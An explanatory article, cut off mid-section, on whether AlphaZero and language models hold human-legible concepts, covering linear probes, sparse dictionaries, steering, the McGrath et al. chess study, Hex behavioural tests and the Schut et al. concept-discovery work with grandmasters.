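# Human concepts in AlphaZero and in language models

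## The question, and how concepts are found inside a network

AlphaZero is a game-playing program that the AI laboratory DeepMind presented in 2017. It learned chess without any human games, by playing 44 million games against itself, starting from random moves. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learned mostly from text that people wrote. Researchers have looked for human concepts inside both kinds of system. A concept here is a property of an input that a person can define or learn to recognise, such as "White can capture the black queen".

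Before anyone examined AlphaZero for human concepts, researchers had already found parts of image classifiers that respond to recognisable things, and language models whose internal numbers reproduce the grammatical structure of a sentence. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) pointed out that all of those networks had learned from data that people made, and that people had even chosen the categories for the image classifiers. The networks might therefore have looked understandable only because human concepts had come in with the data. AlphaZero taught itself chess without such data, so the team asked of it: "Having developed without human input, will it be inevitably opaque?"

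The preprint *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) gives a practical reason to look for human concepts in networks. If strong networks represent nothing that resembles human concepts, people will struggle to follow even a faithful explanation of what those networks do. The study found many human concepts in AlphaZero, but this leaves open whether training on human text makes a network more legible than self-play does. Here, a representation (the form in which a network holds some piece of information) is legible if it matches, by a stated test, a concept that people have or can learn.

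### Networks, layers and activations

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. The input is a list of numbers that passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple rule, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Training changes the weights, and afterwards they stay fixed. The numbers a layer outputs are its activations, which vary with the input. A layer's activations for one input form a vector, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension per activation.

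AlphaZero's chess input is a stack of 119 grids of eight by eight squares. Most of them mark where each type of piece stands, now and in the seven positions before; the rest hold facts such as castling rights. Twenty blocks of layers follow, each with 16,384 activations. Every block adds something to what it received:

activations after block d + 1 = activations after block d + (what block d + 1 computes from them)

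After the last block, the network splits into two short branches, one producing a probability for every move and the other an estimate of the game's result. A language model has much the same structure. Its input is text split into tokens (words and fragments of words), its layers also add to a running vector, and its output is a probability for every possible next token. This similarity lets researchers use the same methods on both.

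### Two ways of training

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero's self-play as a loop. The network begins with random weights. For each position, it outputs move probabilities and a value between −1 and +1 that estimates the result. A look-ahead procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, then explores 800 lines of play, favouring moves to which the network gives a high probability, that lead to good positions, and that the search has seldom tried. AlphaZero picks each move with a probability proportional to how often the search visited it. It plays both sides this way until the game ends. The rules determine the score, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the weights to move the network's probabilities towards the search's visit counts and its value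 towards the actual result.

Some invented numbers make the step concrete. Say the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the position a value of 0.1. The search spends 150 of its 800 visits on the first move, 600 on the second and 50 on the third, and the side to move goes on to win. The error that training tries to shrink is

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the result, v the network's value, π the search's proportions, p the network's probabilities and θ the weights. The first term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The second, with proportions of about 0.19, 0.75 and 0.06, comes to 1.13, most of it because the network underrated the second move. The third is a small penalty on large weights. Training nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the total.

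Nothing in this loop rewards playing like a person, though AlphaZero did receive the rules, an input laid out like a board, and a few settings such as a cap on the length of a game. The same method also worked for shogi and Go, but with a separate network for each game, and a network for chess cannot play Go well, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). We should therefore expect the chess network to contain concepts of chess rather than a general theory of games. McGrath and colleagues studied the network without the look-ahead search that AlphaZero uses to choose moves, so their findings cover only part of how it plays.

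A language model is first trained on existing text. The network reads, for example, "The capital of France is" and gives a probability for each possible next token. If it gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6, the error is −log 0.6, or about 0.51. If it gives 0.1, the error is about 2.30. Training adjusts the weights to make the token that comes next in the text more probable, and repeats this over a huge amount of text. People supplied both the input and the right answer, whereas in chess both came from the search and the rules.

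Developers then train the model further, typically by having it imitate good answers and then using reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This last stage is somewhat like self-play, but it starts from a network already trained on a great deal of human writing, whereas AlphaZero started from random weights.

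### Linear probes

A linear probe tests for a concept the researcher chose beforehand. The researcher gathers inputs, labels each one for the concept, records a layer's activations, and fits a weighted sum of the activations to predict the label. For a yes-or-no concept, the logistic function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the sum into a probability.

For example, suppose a layer has only three activations, and a probe for the concept "White can capture the black queen" has fitted weights of 1.5, −2 and 0 and a constant of −1. On a position with activations (2, 0.5, 1), the sum is 3 − 1 + 0 − 1 = 1, which the probe converts to a 73% probability that the concept is present. On a position with activations (0.2, 1, 3), the sum is −2.7 and the probability is 6%. If the probe's answers are right on positions that weren't used for fitting, the layer encodes the concept in a form that a weighted sum can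 extract.

That finding is more limited than it may sound. The board already determines whether White can capture the queen, and no calculation can add information that the board lacks. A network can only make the information more accessible. McGrath and colleagues therefore ran the same probes on two baselines, the raw input and a network with random weights. They also tried random labels, on which a probe should fail. Only a result above these baselines counts as something that training produced. They took their test positions from a database of human games, but they used these games only to examine the network after its training, and fitting a probe doesn't change the network's weights.

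A good probe score shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) stress that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output, and they recommend probes only as a source of hypotheses. With thousands of activations to choose from, a probe may also pick up a coincidental correlation. To limit this risk, McGrath and colleagues added a penalty that pushes most of the probe's weights to zero. A poor score is only weak evidence that the concept is absent, since the network might hold it in a form that no weighted sum can read.

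Probes also find only the concepts someone thought to look for. Chess is a lucky case because conventional engines such as Stockfish already contain code for concepts like king safety, which can be used to label positions. *Linkpost Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, a post on the Alignment Forum, raises the concern that the approach would be hard to apply in fuzzier domains, where nobody can write such code reliably. Honesty is an obvious example.

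### Sparse dictionaries

A sparse dictionary does without the list of concepts. It rests on the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, a feature being a direction or unit in the activations that responds to one kind of input. This can work if only a few features are active at a time. The dictionary is itself a small network, and its task is to rewrite each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions d out of many:

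x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Training minimizes the squared difference between x and its reconstruction, plus λ times the sum of the z's. A larger λ pushes training toward fewer active features. A common variety, the sparse autoencoder, reconstructs the activations it was given, while a transcoder predicts those of the next layer.

In a small example, the two activations are (1.2, 1.6) and the three directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Two combinations reproduce the activations exactly. One is 1.2 of the first direction plus 1.6 of the second, a total of 2.8, and the other is 2.0 of the third alone. The penalty is lower for the second combination because its total is smaller. The researcher then collects the inputs on which the third feature is most active. If they are all positions with the queen under attack, the feature gets that label. In practice, the dictionaries are far too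 big to label by hand, so a language model writes each description, which is scored by how well a model can use it to predict where the feature will be active.

A dictionary can turn up something nobody expected. But the method assumes that features have a particular form, and it produces a decomposition whether or not they do. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen, then tested four dictionary designs on them. With some features common and most rare, as in real networks, the reconstructions accounted for 71% of the variance, but three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. The team also tested dictionaries on real language models, holding part of each dictionary at or near random values. These dictionaries scored 0.87 for readability,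 compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the dictionary. In many settings, the features of the randomised network scored about as high for readability as those of a trained one, so a high score does not prove that a model has human concepts. The features themselves differed, however. In the random networks they mostly responded to one token or a handful, while in the trained networks they became less tied to single tokens in later layers. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also found little similarity between the features of randomised and trained versions of a model, even at the same layer. These results suggest that training does affect which features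 a dictionary finds, but that the usual score is a bad measure of this effect.

### Steering

Steering is a causal test. The researcher adds or removes a feature while the network runs, and checks whether the output changes.

In the earlier example, the activations (1.2, 1.6) consist entirely of the feature "queen under attack". Suppose the rest of the network adds the two numbers, subtracts 2 and applies the logistic function to get the probability of moving the queen to safety. The result is 0.8 before the logistic function and 69% after it. Removing the feature changes the activations to (0, 0) and lowers the probability to 12%, while doubling it raises the probability to 97%. Suppose a second network instead applies the logistic function to 0.8 times the first activation minus 0.6 times the second. That difference is 0 whether the feature is left alone, removed or doubled, so the probability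 stays at 50%. A probe would read the feature equally well in both networks, but only the first network uses it.

Real networks can detect a concept in more than one way. *Understanding RL Vision*, a 2020 study by Hilton and colleagues, examined a network that played CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges hazards to reach a coin. The team identified a feature for buzzsaws and edited the weights to blind the network to it, which amounts to a permanent form of steering. Deaths by buzzsaw rose from 0.37% of levels to 12.76%, while deaths from enemies moving left stayed at 0.16%, so the feature evidently did detect buzzsaws. However, when the team left the network intact and made the buzzsaws invisible on the screen, it failed on 32% of levels because of them. The edited network did better than that, so it must have had some other way of detecting buzzsaws that the analysis had missed.

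A strong push can also drive a network into a state that no real input would produce, and its behaviour there may be a poor guide to normal operation. A successful edit also doesn't prove that the feature is one of the network's own working parts. In Korznikov and colleagues' causal editing test, the partly random dictionaries scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. I still think steering is better evidence than probing that a network uses a concept, as long as the effect is specific, as it was with the buzzsaws.

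### Explanations to tell apart

Two hypotheses could explain why a network would be legible. The human-data hypothesis is that networks hold human concepts because they learned from data that humans made. The domain-structure hypothesis is that any system that becomes good at a task tends to find the same useful concepts, whoever made the data. The forum post *ASoT Natural Abstractions and AlphaZero* cites the AlphaZero result as support for a view like the second.

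Variety in the training data is another possible explanation. Hilton and colleagues proposed that interpretable features tend to appear when the training data are diverse enough. When they trained on only 100 fixed game levels, the features became much harder to interpret, though they called the idea "highly unproven". The text that language models train on is written by humans and is also very varied, so comparing a chess program with a chatbot cannot separate the effects of these two properties.

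Heap and colleagues suggest that language may suit sparse dictionaries unusually well. A word like "serendipitous" is rare, and its rarity goes along with a distinct meaning. A useful chess concept such as the knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once, need not be rare. A dictionary could therefore make a language model look easier to interpret than a chess network even if both held equally human concepts.

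These explanations can all be partly true, and "human data" can mean either games or text. A network can learn from human games without any text. DeepChess, an earlier program that Silver and colleagues describe, learned to evaluate positions from a database of expert games and reached a strong grandmaster level. Human games reflect the players' choices, including which positions come up and which plans people think are worth trying. Human text also contains the names people give to concepts. A model trained to predict chess commentary has to predict the word "fork" in the right places, so distinguishing forks from other tactics directly lowers its error. A network that learns from moves alone, whether a grandmaster's or its own, benefits from that distinction only if it helps to predict or win games.

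## Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath's team used probes to find many human chess concepts in AlphaZero. If the human-data hypothesis were the whole explanation, the probes should have found very little, because AlphaZero trained without human games. The probes couldn't read some concepts, and others became harder to read as the network got stronger.

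### Concepts, positions and probes

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function that takes a chess position and returns a number. The function for "bishop pair", for instance, returns 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Many of their functions came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that rates a position by combining hand-designed sub-scores, such as material (the worth of each side's pieces), mobility (how freely the pieces can move), king safety, threats and space. The team used the total score and the sub-scores as concepts and wrote code for 116 more. These included whether the side to move is in check, whether it can capture the enemy queen, and whether one of its pawns is pinned to the king, meaning that the pawn shields the king from an attacking piece.

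The positions came from 100,000 games picked at random from the archive of ChessBase, a chess software company. After removing duplicates, the team fitted each probe for a numerical concept on 100,000 positions and tested it on 30,000 others. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, so that a probe couldn't score well on a rare concept by always predicting "no".

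They fitted a separate probe for every concept, at each of the network's 20 blocks, and for many checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. The input to a probe at block d is the vector z of that block's 16,384 activations. Its output is

g(z) = w · z + b for a numerical concept

g(z) = σ(w · z + b) for a yes-or-no concept

where w is a list of weights, b is a constant and σ is the logistic function. Fitting looks for the w and b that minimise

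average of (g(z) − c)² + λ · (sum of the absolute values of the weights)

where c is the true value of the concept. The team chose λ, the strength of the penalty on the weights, by checking which value worked best on positions left out of the fitting.

The score for a numerical concept is r², the share of the concept's variation that the probe accounts for on the test positions:

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − average c)²

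Suppose four positions have Stockfish scores of −2, 0, 0 and 2, and the probe predicts −1, 0, 1 and 2. The squared errors add up to 2, and the scores' squared distances from their average add up to 8, so r² is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. r² is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that always predicts the average. For yes-or-no concepts, the team rescaled the percentage of correct answers so that guessing also gives 0.

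They then plotted each concept's probe score at every block and every checkpoint, in what they call a what-when-where plot. Two of the baselines lie along its edges, the raw board at block zero and the network with random weights at training step zero. The probes for random labels scored zero everywhere.

### When and where the concepts appear

Training ran for a million steps. For many concepts, probe scores stay low throughout the network until about step 32,000 and then climb quickly. After that, the score typically rises from block to block and levels off after about block 10. Stockfish's total score is one of the concepts that follow this pattern. According to the 2021 preprint of the study, probes predict it with an r² above 0.75 from block 10 on once training has reached 64,000 steps.

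DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's network, so outside researchers cannot rerun the probes on it. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (Hammersborg and Strümke, 2023) used the nearest substitute, a network with the same architecture from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that trains chess networks by self-play on volunteers' computers. The paper probed 12 checkpoints for eight concepts, with random labels as a control, and reported a "striking similarity" to the original plots. The network first learned to represent being in check, and soon afterwards threats to either queen.

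This supports the basic finding, but the eight concepts are easy. Each either follows closely from the rules, like an available checkmate, or can be seen from a simple look at the board, like two pawns on the same file. None is a Stockfish sub-score such as king safety or mobility, where agreement between a self-taught network and human judgement would be more surprising.

### Piece values

McGrath and colleagues also worked from the output end, and tried to predict the network's own estimate of the result, v, from human concepts alone:

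predicted v = tanh(w · c + b)

Here c is a list of concept values for the position, and tanh squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1.

In the first version, c held only the differences between the two sides in numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Suppose the fitted weights were 0.1 for a pawn and 0.3 for a knight. A player who is a knight up and a pawn down would get 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, and a predicted value of about 0.197. The knight's weight is three times the pawn's, so a knight would be worth three pawns to this network. AlphaZero was not given any piece values, but after 128,000 steps the ratios of the real weights to the pawn's had moved towards the values commonly taught to beginners (3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook, 9 for a queen). The estimates combine three training runs that started from different random weights.

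The second version used six of Stockfish's broader concepts. Material and space were the first to be detectably related to the network's estimate, at 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility became detectably related to it only after 8,000 steps and mattered much more from 32,000 on, at about the time many concepts became detectable with probes. Material then became somewhat less important as king safety became more important. A ChessBase article about the study compares this sequence to the way people learn chess, first counting pieces and later judging subtler things.

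I find the piece values more persuasive than any single probe because they concern the network's output. But they are still correlations, so a concept can receive a large weight simply because it tends to accompany whatever the network actually computes.

### Twelve positions with a queen to capture

McGrath and colleagues examined the worst 0.05% of predictions made by the probe for Stockfish's total score at block 10 of the fully trained network. In 12 of these positions, the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange.

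In a typical exchange of queens, Black's queen takes White's and White then takes back. Between the two captures White is a queen down, which is worth about nine pawns, but one move later the sides are level again. Stockfish's evaluation function can count the pieces as they stand because Stockfish's search continues through an exchange before applying the function. AlphaZero's search has no such rule and may stop halfway through. The authors therefore suggest that AlphaZero's network had to learn to anticipate the recapture, while Stockfish's function did not.

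If this explanation is right, the probe failed to predict Stockfish's number because the network's own assessment of the position was more accurate. That assessment would also be closer to a human player's, since no competent player halfway through a queen trade believes the game is lost. A poor match with a Stockfish formula is therefore weaker evidence that AlphaZero thinks unlike humans than it first appears. The explanation remains a hypothesis drawn from a dozen positions, though another result fits it. The probe for whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move, which also requires looking a move ahead, becomes more accurate all the way through the network.

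### Concepts that faded or never appeared

Other mismatches are harder to dismiss. The preprint includes pawn concepts that the probes could not detect. Chess players consider pawn structure fundamental to strategy, so this is a real gap in the match between AlphaZero and human chess, even if a failed probe can't prove that the concepts are absent. However, Hammersborg and Strümke could detect doubled pawns in their Leela network, more strongly in the earlier layers than in the later ones.

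Three of Stockfish's sub-scores became readable and then faded:

- **Threats.** The match between Stockfish's score and what a probe could read from AlphaZero first improved during training, then declined as the program became stronger.
- **Material.** After about 100,000 steps, Stockfish's material score became harder to predict from the later blocks.
- **Imbalance.** This is a correction for which pieces a side has in combination, such as a bonus for keeping both bishops. Probes could read it from early blocks but not from the last one, and it ended up with almost no weight in the model of AlphaZero's evaluations.

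Imbalance is fairly easy to explain, since a network doesn't need to carry information to its last block if its output doesn't depend on it. Material is more puzzling because it does help to predict AlphaZero's evaluations. The later blocks may merge it into an overall judgement, leaving no separate count for a probe to find. Stockfish 8's formula for threats is a rough rule written by programmers, and any strong player might outgrow it.

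McGrath and colleagues offer two explanations for the general levelling-off after block 10. The later blocks may be choosing a move, or they may be computing features outside the team's list of concepts. If they are choosing a move, AlphaZero could represent the position in roughly human terms and use that representation to decide. If they are computing other features, human concepts would no longer be enough to describe the part of the network closest to the decision.

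The team looked for unlisted features with non-negative matrix factorisation, which rewrites the activations as sums of a small number of recurring patterns and, like a sparse dictionary, needs no list of concepts. Some patterns recognisably showed the opponent's threats or good candidate moves. Most patterns in the later blocks remained unexplained, and McGrath told ChessBase that there were "loads of factors we don't understand yet". It is unclear whether people could come to understand them. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* later searched the program specifically for concepts missing from human play.

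### A world champion compares the checkpoints

Vladimir Kramnik, the world champion from 2000 to 2007 and one of the study's authors, judged the same development by studying games between successive versions of AlphaZero, before he had seen the study's other results. The team took four checkpoints from one training run, after 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 steps, and had each play the next.

The version at 32,000 training steps won all 100 of its games against the one at 16,000. In Kramnik's view, the weaker version valued pieces only crudely and lost material in exchanges that it misjudged. The version at 64,000 steps then beat the one at 32,000 by 79 wins to 1, with 20 draws. He thought the main difference here was king safety, because the weaker version underestimated attacks against its own king and overestimated its own attacks. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, he again saw improvement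 in judging which attacks would succeed. The stronger version could accept a sacrificed piece, survive the attack and win with the extra material. The published tally for this pairing is 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses, which totals 80 games, although the team generated 100.

Kramnik's account agrees with the measurements, which show that AlphaZero does most of its learning about material between steps 10,000 and 30,000 and that king safety gains weight after that. He hadn't seen the measurements, so they can't have guided him. But grandmasters think in terms of material and king safety, and would describe almost any game that way. His assessment therefore supports the timing of the concepts much better than it supports the claim that AlphaZero uses them.

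### Openings, where the paths diverge

McGrath and colleagues also compared AlphaZero's first moves during training with five centuries of recorded human games. They measured variety by entropy:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

where p is the probability of each move. White has 20 possible first moves. If all are equally likely, H is log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. In general, an entropy of H bits is as much variety as an even choice among 2ᴴ moves.

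The untrained network's entropy is 4.32 bits, because it gives every move about the same probability. After a million training steps, the average over several training runs is 2.86 bits, equivalent to about seven equally likely moves. In human play, entropy rose over time. It was only 0.33 bits in games from 1400 to 1800, because nearly everyone began by advancing the king's pawn two squares. By the end of the twentieth century, it had reached 1.87 bits in top-level play, equivalent to almost four equally likely moves.

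The two histories are not fully comparable, because human records come mostly from fairly strong players who knew what others had played, whereas AlphaZero's history includes its time as a complete beginner. The paper also warns against reading much into AlphaZero's exact preferences, because self-play consists of quick games with randomness added to encourage exploration. Even so, AlphaZero clearly did not retrace the history of human chess.

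AlphaZero quickly settled on human-looking openings during training. When White advances the king's pawn, four of Black's 20 possible replies are classical favourites. An untrained network gives these four a combined probability of 20%. Between steps 25,000 and 60,000, the figure rose to 80%. Many concepts become readable in the network during roughly the same period, and the researchers suspect that it could recognise good openings once it represented what makes them good. They compare this sudden change to jumps that others have observed in the training of language models.

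Separate training runs did not always end in the same place, however. The Ruy Lopez is one of the oldest openings in chess, and it begins with White's bishop attacking the knight that defends Black's king's pawn. Black has two main replies. One is to challenge the bishop with the a-pawn, and the other, the Berlin defence, is to bring out the second knight. Many experts now consider them equally good, partly because Kramnik championed the Berlin at the highest level. Four runs of AlphaZero gave these probabilities after a million steps:

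| Training run | Berlin defence | Pawn to a6 | Bishop to c5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% |

The split is consistent with the domain-structure hypothesis, which predicts agreement only where the game rewards one answer over another. A player who misjudges the value of a rook loses games, so training corrects the mistake. If two replies are equally good, the results favour neither, and small accidents early in training can determine which one the system prefers. We should therefore expect independently trained systems to share the concepts that matter for winning but to differ in which of several equally good moves they prefer.

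### How far the result goes

The study rules out the strictest form of the human-data hypothesis, because it shows that a network can hold many human concepts without having learned from human data. It doesn't show whether human data would have made AlphaZero more legible, because it did not include a matching network trained on human games.

An r² of 0.75 means that the activations account for three quarters of the variation in a human concept. It doesn't measure how much of the activations human concepts account for. A network could score highly on every concept on the list and still use most of its capacity for things nobody has named, which these probes could not have detected.

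Probe results may also depend on the choice of positions. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, a study of AlphaZero on the board game Hex, that AlphaZero did not train on human games. Positions from human games reflect human habits, and some concepts may regularly occur together in them. A probe could then succeed by detecting a different concept that often occurs with the intended one. Positions from AlphaZero's own games might give lower scores, or reveal features that are rarely needed in human games.

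Chess is a human invention, and its rules already contain several of the concepts. Any program that plays legal chess has to respond correctly to check, and any program that wins has to recognise checkmate, so researchers were almost certain to find these concepts in AlphaZero. The case for the domain-structure hypothesis rests more on concepts such as mobility, king safety and the relative values of the pieces, which are not in the rules and which people had to work out from experience.

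### Testing whether concepts are used: Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of six-sided cells, and each tries to connect two opposite edges with an unbroken chain. As in chess, players have names for useful patterns. One is the bridge, in which two stones of the same colour both touch the same two empty cells. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player can fill the other, so the stones are effectively connected.

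Lovering and colleagues examined nine such concepts in an AlphaZero-style agent. They fitted probes to its layers, with shuffled boards as a control, and then added behavioural tests. Unlike a probe, a behavioural test puts the agent in a position where a player who has the concept would act on it, and checks whether the agent chooses the right move. For example, a player who understands bridges will answer an intrusion by taking the other cell.

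The agent passed many of these tests earlier in training than the probe results would lead us to expect, because the tree search finds concepts before the network encodes them. This order makes sense, since training pushes the network towards moves that the search has already found. In the chess study, McGrath and colleagues examined the network alone, so the complete program may well have played in line with some concepts before step 32,000, when the probes began to detect them.

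The Hex team also found that concepts related to short-term planning near the end of the game were easiest to read in the final layers, while those related to long-term planning were easiest to read in the middle layers. The chess results were similar. Threats of immediate checkmate became easier to read all the way to the end of the network, while the readability of many other concepts levelled off or fell. Some of this decline in AlphaZero's later blocks may therefore reflect a shift towards immediate tactics rather than a departure from human concepts altogether.

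The agent did less well on dead cells, which in Hex are empty cells where a stone of either colour can no longer affect the result. It played into them in 25% of the tests, wasting a move each time. This may be a gap in its understanding, but it may also be harmless. Self-play rewards winning but not winning quickly, so an agent that is already certain to win loses nothing by wasting a move.

Behavioural tests still don't show whether the concept that a probe detects influences the agent's move. An agent could answer every intrusion into a bridge correctly because its search finds the reply afresh each time, even if the representation of bridges in its network does not influence the move. Steering could rule this out, but neither the Hex study nor the chess study used it.

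## AlphaZero's new concepts and the grandmasters who studied them

The probes in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* could find only the concepts on the researchers' list, and much of what AlphaZero's later blocks compute remained unexplained. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that no one had listed in advance. They extracted candidates from the network, turned the most promising ones into chess puzzles, and used the puzzles to try to teach the concepts to four of the world's strongest players. If people can learn such concepts, they can understand more of AlphaZero than a comparison with existing chess theory would suggest.

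The preprint appeared in 2025 as the journal article *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. Schut (2025) describes the same experiment at greater length and is more open about its weak points in the doctoral thesis *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*.

### Machine knowledge and human knowledge

Schut and her co-authors write M for a machine's knowledge and H for human knowledge. A probe for king safety tests for a concept in the overlap, M ∩ H. Schut's team targets M − H, the knowledge that only the machine has, rather than H − M, which only people have. Their best-known example is the 37th move that DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in the second game of its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move astonished both Lee and the commentators, and players still discuss it.

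A program could have exactly a grandmaster's ideas and win by calculating further, so beating humans at chess doesn't prove that M − H contains anything. The authors accept this, and distinguish raw computing power from two other possible sources of superhuman play: knowledge that people lack, and new ways of reasoning with knowledge they already have. They count both of these as superhuman knowledge. M − H therefore includes familiar ideas used where no human would think to use them, which makes it broader than the phrase "new concepts" might suggest.

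They define a concept as "a unit of knowledge", meaning something useful for a task and free of irrelevant detail, and they represent it as a vector, or list of numbers, in the network's activations. They ask whether it corresponds to anything a person could recognise only at the end of the process.

### From rejected moves to a vector

The search for concepts started from positions that are difficult even for strong versions of AlphaZero. According to Schut, the program played 1,308 games from a wide range of openings. The team kept 3,974 positions in which two versions from late in training preferred different moves and the choice affected the stronger version's evaluation. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo rating scale, and both were already stronger than any human, so the difference between them was probably not basic chess knowledge.

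For each position, AlphaZero's tree search produces the line of play that it prefers and many others that it examines and rejects. The team assumed that there is a reason for the preference, and that the reason is a concept which is more strongly present along the chosen line than along the rejected ones. They therefore looked for a vector v such that, at every step,

v · (activations on the chosen line) ≥ v · (activations on the rejected line)

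The team chose the vector that satisfies this and whose entries have the smallest total size, ignoring signs, which pushes most of the entries to zero. For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality is reversed. The team discarded pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since the choice between them could be arbitrary. They also added rejected lines that branch off one or more moves into the plan.

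Suppose a layer has three activations and the lines are two steps long. On the chosen line the activations are (3, 1, 4) and then (2, 2, 1). On the rejected line they are (1, 0, 4) and then (1, 1.5, 1). A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality as written, so suppose the chosen line must score at least 1 more than the rejected line at each step. The vector (1, 0, 0) gives the chosen line scores of 3 and 2 and the rejected line scores of 1 and 1, so the margins are 2 and 1. The vector (0, 2, 0) produces the same margins, but its entries add up to 2 instead of 1. The method would return (1, 0, 0), and the first activation would be the candidate concept.

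A layer in AlphaZero has up to 16,384 activations, and one position supplies few constraints by comparison, so some vector will nearly always satisfy them. Finding one is therefore not evidence of a concept. Schut notes that many of the vectors represent familiar concepts or apply to only one position.

The method does work on concepts that people already know. In the last layer before the network splits into its two branches, vectors fitted to labelled examples passed the same kind of test on unseen positions 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for the themes of a published set of strategy puzzles, and 76% for Stockfish's sub-scores. Schut also steered the network by pushing its activations towards a theme's vector. This made it solve more of that theme's puzzles, and the vectors that had done best on unseen positions helped the most. This is the causal evidence that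 the earlier probe studies of chess and Hex lacked, but it concerns familiar themes and doesn't show that AlphaZero relies on the vectors later presented as new.

### Teaching a weaker AlphaZero

The team sorted the candidates by testing whether a weaker player could learn from them. For each vector, they collected prototypes, which are positions where the vector also scores AlphaZero's chosen line above a rejected one. The student was the latest earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero that chose the same best move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. This checkpoint could play chess but apparently played these positions poorly.

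Training then moved the student's move probabilities towards the teacher's on some of the prototypes. The quantity to shrink, for each position, was

Σ p(teacher) · log [p(teacher) / p(student)]

where the sum runs over the possible moves. If the teacher gives two moves probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the student gives both 0.5, this comes to about 0.19. It is zero when they agree. After 50 passes through the training positions, the team counted how often student and teacher chose the same move on prototypes that the student had not seen. In the examples that the journal version presents, a student taken from step 16,000 of AlphaZero's training reached a level of agreement that self-play would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 steps to produce.

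This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The authors attribute that figure to the rule for choosing a student, so many of the rejected vectors may have been things that early checkpoints already knew, rather than things that no student could learn. Either way, the concepts the grandmasters later saw had been strictly selected for teachability. Their results don't show how much of AlphaZero's unfamiliar knowledge people could learn, because the team had already removed the hardest material.

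As a control, other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, with AlphaZero's moves as the answers. They improved much less on the concept's positions, which suggests that the prototypes share something. However, the students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions. The prototypes seem to be better training material in general, and part of what the students gained had nothing to do with any particular concept. This makes it hard to attribute improvement to the concept, and the problem is worse when the students are people.

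### Comparing AlphaZero's games with human games

A teachable concept might already be known to people. To look for concepts that people lack, the team ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, then compared the rank of the two sets of activations. Rank is the number of independent directions in a set of vectors. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) have rank 2 because the third is the sum of the first two.

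| Where in the network | AlphaZero's games | Human games | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 728 | 730 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19, the last before the split | 8,269 | 7,857 | 16,384 |
| Layer 23, in the branch that chooses moves | 6,771 | 6,544 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, AlphaZero's games occupy 412 more directions than human games do, a difference of about 5%. The inputs have nearly equal ranks, with the human games' slightly higher, so the difference isn't simply due to a wider variety of boards in AlphaZero's games. The researchers took this as a hint that the layer may hold concepts that arise in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, and concentrated their search on layers 19 and 23.

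The difference in rank is only a hint. Rank counts directions, and a direction need not be a concept. Purely random activations, for example, would have a higher rank than either set of games. AlphaZero also trained on its own games, so it would be unsurprising if its activations varied somewhat more on positions from such games. The totals don't show whether the directions from human games all lie within those from AlphaZero's games, and the published figures have no margin of error. Most importantly, both sets of activations come from AlphaZero's network, so the comparison is about how AlphaZero represents positions that humans reach, not what humans know.

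The novelty filter uses the same two sets of activations to judge individual concepts. From each set, the team extracted a list of basis vectors, starting with the directions that matter most. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the first k entries of each list. The novelty score is

(error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

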